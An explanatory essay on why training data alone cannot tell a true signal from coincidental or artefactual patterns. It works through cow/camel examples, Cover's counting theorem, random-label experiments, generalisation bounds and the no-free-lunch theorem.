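# Why a learning system cannot tell the true signal from a coincidental pattern by its training data alone

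## What is the argument?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of it is classification, in which a program receives an item, such as a photograph, and assigns it one category from a fixed list. Course slides from the University of Central Florida compare the task to a multiple-choice question with the options kitten, bunny and puppy. To build a classifier, designers collect items, label each with the right category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels.

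A program can separate cows from camels by the shape of the animal or by the colour of the ground. If every cow in the training examples stands on grass and every camel on sand, both methods give the same answers. The argument is that the examples therefore give no reason to prefer shape, so if the program does come to rely on shape, something other than the examples caused it.

### How a classifier learns

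A photograph with its category attached is a labelled example, and the examples a program learns from are its training data. A feature is a measurement of an example. CSE 163's *Machine Learning and Images*, a university course text, counts any number computed from the data as a feature, so the average greenness of a picture and the number of humps in an outline both qualify. For a long time engineers chose features by hand, so they had to state what they thought mattered. Deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of simple arithmetic, derive their own features from the pixels. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the features useful on the training data need not be the ones a developer would have picked.

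The model itself is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, which practitioners call weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which aims to lower the average error

L(f) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of examples, xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer.

Models differ in capacity, which is how many different labellings of a dataset they can fit. Ten photographs can be labelled "cow" or "camel" in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A model that measures only greenness and applies a single cut-off can reproduce at most 20 of these, because it must give all the pictures on the same side of the cut-off the same label. A large neural network can typically reproduce all 1,024, including the nonsensical ones. The capacity that lets it fit the outline of a cow from any angle also lets it fit many other patterns.

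### Cows, camels and a camera mark

People mostly photograph camels in deserts and cows in pastures, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs tends to call a cow a camel when the background is yellow. Bell and Wang trace this standard example to Beery and colleagues (2018), by way of Arjovsky and colleagues (2019).

Suppose a team has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. The cow pictures come from dairy farms, where the camera prints a small date in one corner. The camel pictures come from a tour company whose camera prints nothing. Body shape separates the cows from the camels, and so do background colour and the date stamp. So does some meaningless pattern, perhaps a weighted sum of two thousand scattered pixels that is higher for the cows only in these pictures. Now suppose a labeller mistakenly marks the forty brown cows that are lying down as camels. Body shape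 then matches only 960 of the labels, while the rule "camels, plus brown cows lying down" matches all 1,000.

The true signal is the pattern that the designers intend the system to use and that still holds where they will use it, which here is body shape. Any other pattern that predicts the training labels is a spurious pattern, and it can arise in two ways. A coincidental pattern, like the weighted sum of pixels, holds only in the particular sample and disappears in new photographs from the same source. An artefact, like the date stamp or the forty cows, comes from how people collected or labelled the data and persists in those new photographs. A shortcut is a spurious pattern that a trained system relies on.

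Background colour is a slightly awkward case because cows do live on grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships like this one. Still, a collection with no cows on beaches reflects where people took their pictures, and in testing the grass behaves just as the date stamp does.

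### What a held-out test can find

The standard check on what a model has learned is the held-out test. Before training, developers set aside some of the photographs at random, say 200 of the 1,000, and afterwards they count how many of those the model labels correctly. The weighted sum of pixels fails this test. If the team found the sum by fitting the other 800 photographs, it has no connection with the labels of the 200 and gets about 100 of them right, the same as random guessing.

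The date stamp passes the held-out test because the 200 held-out photographs came from the same farms and tour company as the training photographs, so every cow picture among them has the stamp in its corner. Without the labelling mistake, the stamp and body shape would both score 200 out of 200. With the mistake, the wrong rule gets the higher score. About eight of the forty mislabelled cows are in the held-out set, so body shape scores about 192, while the rule that reproduces the labeller's mistake scores 200.

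| Pattern | Kind | Held-out photographs, same source | Photographs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body shape | True signal | Holds, apart from wrong labels | Holds |
| Background colour | Artefact of collection | Holds | Fails for a cow on sand |
| Date stamp | Artefact of collection | Holds | Fails when the camera changes |
| "Brown cows lying down are camels" | Artefact of labelling | Holds, since the same slip is in the labels | Fails |
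| Weighted sum of scattered pixels | Coincidence | Fails | Fails |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules solve both the training and held-out images: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test drawn from the same source as the training data can distinguish these rules. That takes a stress test, an evaluation built so that models relying on different patterns give different answers. For example, images with randomised sizes would rule out pixel counting.

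More data of the same kind does not help much. A coincidence in 1,000 photographs will seldom hold across 100,000, but a date stamp on every farm picture will remain however many farm pictures the team buys. Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large real-world datasets usually still contain many patterns that a system can use as shortcuts. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) shows web photographs of bird feeders without birds that a classifier labelled as hummingbirds.

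MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports on chest X-ray models that researchers moved from one hospital to another. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second, and a high average score there hid the failure.

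### Four senses of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. The link between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, because the moon affects both and changing the tides would not change the brightness. But Bell and Wang point out that a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else by "spurious". Bell and Wang closely read 65 papers, most of them from a random sample, and found four senses in use: a pattern is spurious if it is not relevant to the task, if it does not generalise to new data, if a human would not use it, or if relying on it does harm.

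The first three senses agree in the example of grass and cows. Grass is not part of a cow, a rule that relies on grass fails when the cow is on a beach, and a person would look at the animal. Harm is better illustrated by Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down women's résumés because it had learned from the résumés of a mostly male workforce. Even if that pattern predicts past decisions well, nobody should use it.

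A pattern can also count as the true signal in one sense but not in another. If a network found a real sign of disease in X-rays that no radiologist had noticed, the sign would fail the test of human-likeness, but most doctors would welcome it. Generalisation also has to be defined for particular conditions, because every pattern breaks under some conceivable change, and requiring patterns to hold under all changes would make every one of them spurious. The true signal is the pattern that designers intend and that holds where they will use the system, a definition that combines relevance with generalisation to a stated setting.

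Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what the developer or user wants. If the date stamp is spurious because of what the team wants and where they will use the classifier, studying the 1,000 photographs more closely will not show that it is spurious, because neither fact is in the photographs.

### The argument in steps

1. Many patterns fit the training labels, and a high-capacity model can express a great number of them.
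2. Most of those patterns are not the true signal.
3. The training objective gives the same score to any two patterns that agree on every training example.
4. Training nevertheless ends with one model, so something other than the data picks it out.
5. That something is not an understanding of cows, of camels or of what the designers had in mind.

Whether the trained system relies on the true signal therefore depends on chance, on which patterns the collectors let into the data, and on the learning method's inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data leads the method to return one fitting pattern rather than another.

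The proof of step 1 is a counting argument, but experiments already make the step plausible. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* describes training classifiers on images with over 90 percent of each image masked. People could find little of note in the remaining pixels, yet the classifiers lost minimal test accuracy. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or ate refried beans. A knee is unlikely to hold a true signal for eating refried beans, so the models presumably used something else about the patients or the clinics that happened to correlate with the answer.

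The count in step 2 shows that the training data alone cannot determine which fitting pattern is the true signal, but it does not show how often networks learn a wrong one. A network would probably learn a wrong pattern if training chose at random among the fitting patterns, with each equally likely, but training does not work that way. A method with a strong bias towards the true signal could find it even among a billion other patterns that fit the data.

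Step 3 follows from the formula for L, which includes the model's outputs only for the N training photographs. Developers often add a penalty, for instance on large weights, which can break ties between patterns. But the penalty expresses the developers' preference, not information from the photographs.

The stars and moons example is good evidence for step 4. The network that learned location was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, could not have taken that shortcut, even with the same training images. Training settings matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) links reliance on spurious patterns to the size of the steps in which training changes the weights. Even two runs that differ only in their random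 seed can produce models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification.

Step 5 is the most open to dispute, because "understanding" can mean several things. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule of caution from animal psychology, which is not to credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. They add that networks may well acquire such abilities, so the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims understanding but does not show that understanding is absent. Step 5 is safer if limited to the claim that nothing in the training procedure checks what the system learns against what its designers intended.

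*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports an informal experiment that trained a large language model to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, although the intended distinction was code against prose. It could presumably tell code from prose as well as Spanish from English, so it did not lack the concept it needed. A person given the same two sets of training examples without explanation could not have known which difference mattered either.

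### Who has made it

The worry is older than deep networks. Psychologists call it unintended cue learning when an animal solves an experiment by the wrong means. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour until researchers worked out that they were smelling the paint. The same paper comes close to the full argument for machine learning when it states that a network cannot infer the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut from the training data. Bell and Wang add that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

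David Chapman (2025, the year of the audiobook) gives a sceptical popular account in the chapter on classifying images in *Gradient Dissent*, the companion to his book *Better without AI*. According to the chapter's summary, image classifiers get their power from checking for a vast number of "simple, shallow patterns" in parallel. Chapman had also remarked publicly in February 2016 that classifiers probably use colour and texture in ways that "cheat", according to the notes to the audiobook episode, Fluidity's *Classifying Images* (2025).

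The claim that trained classifiers rely on shallow patterns is logically separate from the five steps. A network could track body shape quite faithfully by combining many shallow patterns, or it could learn one deep, elegant rule that is wrong. The most often cited evidence for shallowness is that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* quotes a researcher who finds this unsurprising, since far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. *Are CNNs Actually Texture Biased?*, an explainer of a later paper, relays the objection that such hybrid pictures merely confuse networks, and that a fairer test would remove shape, texture or colour one at a time and measure how much performance drops.

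### Two readings of "no principled reason"

People sometimes sum up the argument by saying that a learning system has no principled reason to prefer the true signal. On one reading, this means that it has no such reason without assumptions. The photographs alone give no reason to prefer body shape to the date stamp, but the photographs combined with some further belief may. The cow and camel team knows that cameras add the date stamps and that other farms have other cameras. This gives the team an excellent reason to discount the stamp, which it can do by cropping the corners or adding cow pictures without a stamp. Geirhos and colleagues make this version of the argument when they write that data "cannot replace making assumptions".

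On the other, stronger reading, there is no reason to prefer any assumption over its rivals. The team's belief about cameras rests on past experience of cameras, and past experience fits many different futures, just as the photographs fit many different rules. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. If it undermines what the network learns, it also undermines what the team and everyone else learn from experience, so it cannot explain why a cow classifier is less trustworthy than a farmer. The practical warning about shortcuts depends only on the weaker reading.

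## How many patterns fit by coincidence?

Many patterns fit the training labels, some of them only by luck. Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air quality, which came from sampling error and was corrected by a new sample. How many coincidental fits to expect depends on how many patterns the learner can choose from and how many examples each pattern has to match.

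### Perfect matches

A yes/no feature may have nothing to do with the animal, such as whether the photograph's file size is an even number of bytes. Such a feature matches the label on each photograph with probability 1/2, like a coin toss, so it matches all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

For 20 photographs, ten of each animal, the chance that such a feature matches every label is one in 1,048,576. A learner that can check a million independent features like this will find 0.95 perfect matches on average and has about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one. If it can also use a feature in reverse, so that an even file size means "camel", the expected number doubles to 1.9.

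Each further photograph halves the number of features that still match by coincidence. With 30 photographs, the chance that any of the million features matches perfectly is about one in a thousand. With the cow and camel team's 1,000 photographs, the chance for a given feature is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so no list of features that anyone could write down would contain a coincidental match.

A learner can also combine features, and this freedom matters more than the number of features. A million yes/no features form about 500 billion pairs, and for each pair a learner can ask whether the two features agree on a given photograph. The answer is again a coin toss. With these pairs allowed, the learner should expect about one lucky match at 39 photographs instead of 20.

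### Near matches

Partial matches disappear much more slowly than perfect ones. The usual measure of a partial match is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities vary together. When two yes/no variables are each half yes and half no, a correlation of r means they agree on (1 + r)/2 of the examples, so a correlation of 0.5 means 75 percent agreement.

An unrelated feature rarely has a correlation of exactly zero with the labels. Over repeated samples its correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance of landing more than z standard deviations out falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the largest of p such correlations lies near the z for which p · e^(−z²/2) = 1. That gives z = √(2 ln p), and therefore

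largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n).

For a million features and 100 examples, the formula gives 0.53. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive a finer law whose correction terms lower the typical value to about 0.50. Strictly, their law requires far more examples relative to the number of features, so 0.50 is only a rough estimate. A direct count with coin tosses gives a similar result. The best of a million unrelated yes/no features typically agrees with about 74 of 100 labels, which is a correlation of about 0.48.

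The figure depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of features. Going from a million features to a trillion raises it only from 0.53 to 0.74. Staying at a million features but going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts it to 0.05, where the luckiest feature is right about 53 percent of the time.

Fan and colleagues also let the learner combine features. They define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation that any weighted sum of s features, chosen from p, reaches with pure noise. Their example uses gene measurements from 90 people. A standard selection method chose 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. Even with no real connection, the best single measurement out of 47,292 would reach about 0.49 by the formula above, and simulations by Fan and colleagues show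 that the maximum rises quickly as s grows. They propose calling a discovery spurious if its correlation is no higher than the 90th or 95th percentile of what noise produces under the same search.

### Weighted sums and Cover's theorem

Weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many weighted sums, but we can still count the labellings they reproduce. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem gives this count. It is usually cited from his 1965 paper, but Cover (1964) had already set it out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, crediting several predecessors and tracing the proof to the mathematician Schläfli.

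Picture each example as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. A weighted sum with a cut-off at zero divides the space by a flat surface through the origin, and every point on one side gets the label "cow". Suppose the N points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. In three dimensions, this rules out three points on one plane through the origin. The number of labellings that some flat surface can produce is then

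C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling of N points that some surface produces, and add a new point. If one of the surfaces that produce the labelling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the surface through a point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, d − 1), and

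C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

In three dimensions the counts run as follows.

| Points | All labellings | Labellings that a plane through the origin can produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |

For six points the formula gives 2 · (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, half of the 64 possible labellings. It also explains why the greenness classifier could reproduce at most 20 labellings of ten photographs. That classifier has two adjustable numbers, a weight for greenness and a cut-off, and C(10, 2) = 2 · (1 + 9) = 20.

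When d is at least N, the sum covers every term and C(N, d) = 2ᴺ, so the classifier can produce every possible labelling. Once N exceeds d, the share of labellings it can produce falls, reaching one half at N = 2d. Cover therefore put the capacity of such a classifier at two examples per weight. The drop is steep in large problems. With 1,000 photographs, a weighted sum of 500 features can produce half of all labellings, while a weighted sum of 400 features can produce fewer than one in a billion.

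The weighted sum of 2,000 scattered pixels in the cow and camel example was therefore unsurprising. Fitting 1,000 labels means solving 1,000 equations with 2,000 unknown weights, one per pixel. If the photographs are in general position, there are infinitely many solutions, and there would be just as many if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. A curved boundary can fit even more examples with the same number of measurements. Cover's theorem also applies to curved boundaries if their formula is linear in its weights. For example, ten measurements with all their squares and products give a boundary with 66 weights, enough to fit any labelling of 66 examples in general position.

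The same theorem can be used to measure how far the training data settle the label of a new example. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two surfaces both fit the training labels but disagree about the point. By the step in the proof, this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) labellings that a surface can produce. With six training points in three dimensions, a seventh point is ambiguous for 12 of the 32 labellings. With 1,000 photographs and 2,000 weights, a new photograph in general position is always ambiguous, because one sum that fits perfectly classifies it as a cow and another as a camel. Even with ten examples per weight, about one new point in nine is ambiguous in high dimensions, averaged over the labellings that a surface can produce. Cover leaves out two things that would help in practice: examples tend to bunch by category, and some training methods place the boundary midway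 between the groups.

In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that the theorem's assumption of general position usually fails when data lie on a structure with few dimensions. They prove that the number of labellings a weighted sum can produce then depends on how many independent directions the examples span, however many pixels each picture has. If all 1,000 photographs were mixtures of the same 100 basic pictures, a weighted sum of pixels could produce at most C(1000, 100) labellings, a tiny share of the total. Real photographs are only roughly like this. Small differences between them presumably keep most collections in general position, although a sum that relies on those differences may need very large weights.

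37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable, though real labellings never are. This is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict a classifier's error. But when d is at least N and the points are in general position, the classifier can fit every labelling, including the real one, however probable it was.

### Networks trained on random labels

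The theorem shows that fitting weights exist, but training could still fail to find them, and a deep network is not a weighted sum of fixed features. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether training finds fitting weights in deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a truck might be labeled "frog". They then trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and a reduced version of Inception, and two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers, using the same settings as for the correct labels.

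| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

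The networks trained on random labels scored about 10 percent on new pictures, no better than guessing among ten categories, but they had fitted almost every training label. Those labels were one random choice from the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 50,000 pictures with ten categories. Training took longer than with the true labels only by a small constant factor, though Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stall or slow down badly.

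They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network reproduced 95.20 percent of the random labels without any retuning, where guessing would score 0.1 percent. It still reached about 90 percent when the researchers added regularisers, which discourage memorising, for example by penalising large weights. When trained on the true labels without regularisers, the same design classified 59.80 percent of new photographs correctly.

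The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels after the researchers scrambled each picture's pixels in a different order, or replaced the pictures with random noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can evidently learn the signal in the correct labels and memorise the random ones in the same run. Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels, and only with the weight penalty on.

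Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct examples with d measurements each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

The experiment is the standard proof that working networks can fit pure coincidence. The last column of the table suggests that they fit something different when the labels are true. The reasons they generalise despite this capacity need separate discussion.

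### Do large datasets force coincidences?

All the counts so far are of patterns that fit by luck, and more examples reduce their number. But Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that larger datasets make the problem worse. They use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some regularity becomes unavoidable.

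One of their two theorems is van der Waerden's. For any number k, every long enough row of zeros and ones contains k equal digits at equal distances. When k is three, nine digits are always enough. The eight-digit row 01100110 contains no such triple, but adding either digit at the end creates one. The other theorem, Ramsey's, concerns relations between items. In any group of six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers. Similar subgroups of any chosen size must appear once the whole group is large enough.

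These regularities appear even in data generated by tossing coins. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They show by a counting argument that nearly all long strings of digits are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. For instance, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 digits can be compressed by 13.6 percent. They conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

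The theorems are correct, but they don't fully support this conclusion. The patterns they guarantee are tiny compared with the data. In a million coin tosses, the expected number of sets of 35 evenly spaced tosses with the same result is below one, so some sequences of a million tosses contain no such set. The guaranteed pattern therefore covers fewer than 35 of the million positions, whereas a classifier needs a pattern that gets most of the labels right. *Ramsey Theory and Big Data* (Pawliuk, 2018) follows up the argument with Goodman's theorem, which gives the smallest possible number of trios at a party who all know each other or are all strangers. For large parties, that minimum is about a quarter of all trios, which is also the average when a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other.

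The step from "most strings are random" to "most correlations are spurious" is weaker still. It counts all possible databases equally, but real databases are not a uniform sample of them. Photographs, for example, compress very well, unlike random strings. The definition of "spurious" is also too broad, because any finite pattern can turn up in random data, including a perfect match between body shape and the labels of 20 photographs.

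Calude and Longo are right about databases that grow by recording more facts about each item. If a hospital records ten thousand new measurements on the same 90 patients, the number of candidate patterns rises, and so does the strength of the best chance match. But a database can also grow by adding items. If the hospital instead records the same measurements on ten thousand new patients, the set of candidates stays fixed and chance matches get weaker, as the √(2 ln p / n) formula shows.

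### When a bound rules out luck

Statisticians can turn this second kind of growth into a guarantee. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies when we choose one pattern before looking at the data and then draw n examples independently from some source. The pattern's true error rate is its error rate over the whole source. The probability that its error rate on the n examples differs from the true rate by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

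Now fix a list of M patterns. The probability that at least one of them misleads by t or more is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 2M · e^(−2nt²). Mathematicians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum to 5 percent and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n ).

For a million patterns and 10,000 examples, t = √(17.5 / 20,000) ≈ 0.030. With 95 percent confidence, every pattern has a true error within 3 percentage points of its training error. A pattern that is no better than guessing would then have a training error of at least 47 percent, so nobody would mistake it for a good one. For a single pattern the margin would be 1.4 points, so searching a million patterns only about doubles it.

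This is a strong argument that a long list of candidates need not produce convincing coincidences. The argument depends on fixing the list in advance, and it rules out only coincidences, not artefacts such as the date stamp.

For a large network, the list is far too long for the bound to be useful. The weights are in effect continuous, but suppose a computer stores each one in 32 binary digits, which makes the list finite. The small Inception network then has M = 2^(32 × 1,649,402) possible settings, and ln M is about 36.6 million. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the margin t is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 20 billion pictures.

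Researchers can also measure a model's flexibility more finely, without counting its settings. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the model can label in every possible yes/no combination. The resulting margin is proportional to √(dimension / n), which gives a useful limit for a simple classifier with many examples, but not when the dimension exceeds n. Zhang and colleagues note that the dimension does exceed n for deep networks with more weights than examples.

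On randomly labelled CIFAR-10, the small Inception has a setting with no training errors and a true error of about 90 percent. A guarantee that covers every setting of the network, whatever the labels, must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points between training error and true error. The same guarantee applies to the network trained on the true labels, whose actual gap was about 14 points. A tighter guarantee would have to use more than the network's capacity, such as how training chooses among the settings or what the labels are like.

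Developers can avoid the problem by testing the network after training instead of bounding the error beforehand. Once training has finished, the network is a single fixed pattern, however many weights it has. A test on 10,000 held-out examples then measures its true error on data from the same source to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. *Generalization in Classification* warns that this guarantee weakens when the test is reused. If a team scores 20 networks on the same test, the margin that holds for all of them at once grows to 1.8 points, provided the team chose all 20 before seeing any scores.

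## Is there any principled reason to prefer one fitting pattern?

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise at all. Many patterns fit the examples, so the learner needs some "basis for choosing one generalization over another" besides consistency with them (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Without one, it can only repeat the labels it has received.

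Suppose the cow and camel team records only three yes/no facts about each photograph: whether the animal has a hump, whether the ground is sand, and whether there is a date stamp in the corner. These facts allow eight kinds of photograph. A rule assigns "cow" or "camel" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The team labels five of the eight kinds.

| Hump | Sand | Date stamp | Label | Fitting rules that give "camel" | Fitting rules that give "cow" |
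| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Camel | 8 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | Camel | 8 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | Cow | 0 | 8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Cow | 0 | 8 |
| No | No | No | Cow | 0 | 8 |
| No | Yes | No | None yet | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None yet | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | None yet | 4 | 4 |

Eight rules fit all five labels, because a rule can give either label to each of the three unseen kinds. On each unseen kind, four of the rules give one label and four give the other, so a vote among them ties. Labelling a sixth kind leaves four rules, which still tie on the other two kinds.

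Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do a similar count with bowls of oatmeal and find that no learner can beat another. The same holds for the team. Whatever three answers a learner gives for the unseen kinds, all three are correct under one of the eight rules, two are correct under three of them, one is correct under another three, and none is correct under the last. The average is 1.5 correct answers out of three, the same as guessing.

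Now suppose the learner considers only rules that give "camel" when every condition on a list holds, and "cow" otherwise. In university lecture notes, Riddle (1999) says a restriction of this kind let an early method, Candidate-Elimination, go beyond its examples. Riddle adds that a learner without prior assumptions has "no rational basis" for classifying an unseen case.

There are 27 rules of this form, since a rule can require each fact, exclude it or ignore it. Only two of them fit the five labels: "hump" and "hump and no date stamp". Both give "cow" for an animal without a hump on sand in an unstamped picture, so the restriction settles that case. But they disagree about both kinds of photograph that show a hump and a stamp, which are the ones needed to distinguish a rule based on body shape from one that also relies on the camera. A bias can therefore be strong enough for a learner to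 generalise without being strong enough to separate the true signal from a spurious pattern.

### Hume and Goodman

The tie is a small version of a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reconstruction of his argument, neither logic nor experience can justify this expectation. A regularity could stop tomorrow without contradiction, so logic does not guarantee that it will continue. Someone who argues from experience that regularities will continue because they have continued so far is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

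Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in 1954. Even if we were guaranteed that nature is uniform, we would still have to know in which respect. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue if not. Until that date, every green emerald examined fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the first statement implies that emeralds first examined afterwards will be green, and the second that they will be blue. A photographic version would be the rule "go by body shape until 2030 and by the date stamp from then on", which fits every training photograph as well as body shape does.

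Whether "grue" looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts from. It can seem artificial to a speaker who starts with "green" and "blue" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman defined a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green if not. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

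Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish this problem from Hume's. Hume asks what justifies induction, while Goodman's riddle shows how hard it is even to describe the procedure that needs justifying. Goodman's problem arises directly in machine learning because a program needs an exact procedure.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the tie into a general theorem. A learner A, in his setting, is any procedure that turns a training set S into a classifier. The off-training-set error is the classifier's error rate on items that are not in S. A target gives, for each possible item, the probability that its label is "camel". The theorem averages over all targets, drawing each of these probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the exact form that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, for every learner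 and every way of sampling items from a finite or countable collection,

average over targets and training sets of [off-training-set error of A(S)] = 1/2.

Because the average treats each item independently, the labels in the training set carry no information about any other item. An unseen item is equally likely to be a cow or a camel, whatever the learner has seen, so any answer is right half the time. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about a bag of balls. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, whatever the others are, the colors of the balls already drawn are no evidence of the colors of the rest.

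The theorem applies even to absurd learners. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines one scientist who uses cross-validation, which means testing several methods on examples held back from their training and keeping the best one, and another who runs the same tests but keeps the worst. Averaged over all targets, their errors on unseen items are equal.

But the theorem does not show that all methods work equally well in practice, and Wolpert denied from the start that it did. Nor does it show that real problems resemble the average. Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not a picture of the world. The result also depends on how one scores mistakes. It holds when every wrong answer counts equally, but Wolpert notes in a working paper that it fails for squared error. If "cow" is 0, "camel" is 1 and each is equally likely,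 a learner that always answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that always answers 1 averages 0.5.

Wolpert argues that showing real targets are not uniformly distributed is not enough to escape the theorem. He points out that as many non-uniform distributions favour one learner as favour its rival, so a defender has to show that the real distribution suits the particular learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this count gives every distribution equal weight, which repeats the disputed assumption about targets, now applied to distributions. They hold that anyone who draws conclusions from a uniform average has to justify it first.

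They keep a weaker result that doesn't depend on an average. For any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This is enough for Mitchell's conclusion, since it means every such learner has a bias that fails somewhere. It gives no reason to think all biases are equally good.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard methods take two inputs: the data and a model, which here means a list of candidate rules. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest training mistakes. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

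√( ln(number of rules) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training examples. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training mistakes, comes just as close to the worst rule on the list.

For a given list, one method is clearly better than the other. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because, with many possible items and enough examples for the size of the list, nearly every rule is wrong about half the time under the uniform average, so the best and worst rules hardly differ.

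The reply refutes the claim that all learning methods lack justification, but it gives little reason to prefer body shape over the date stamp. The guarantee assumes that the examples in use come from the same source as the training examples. If both rules are on the list and neither makes mistakes on examples from that source, either choice satisfies the guarantee.

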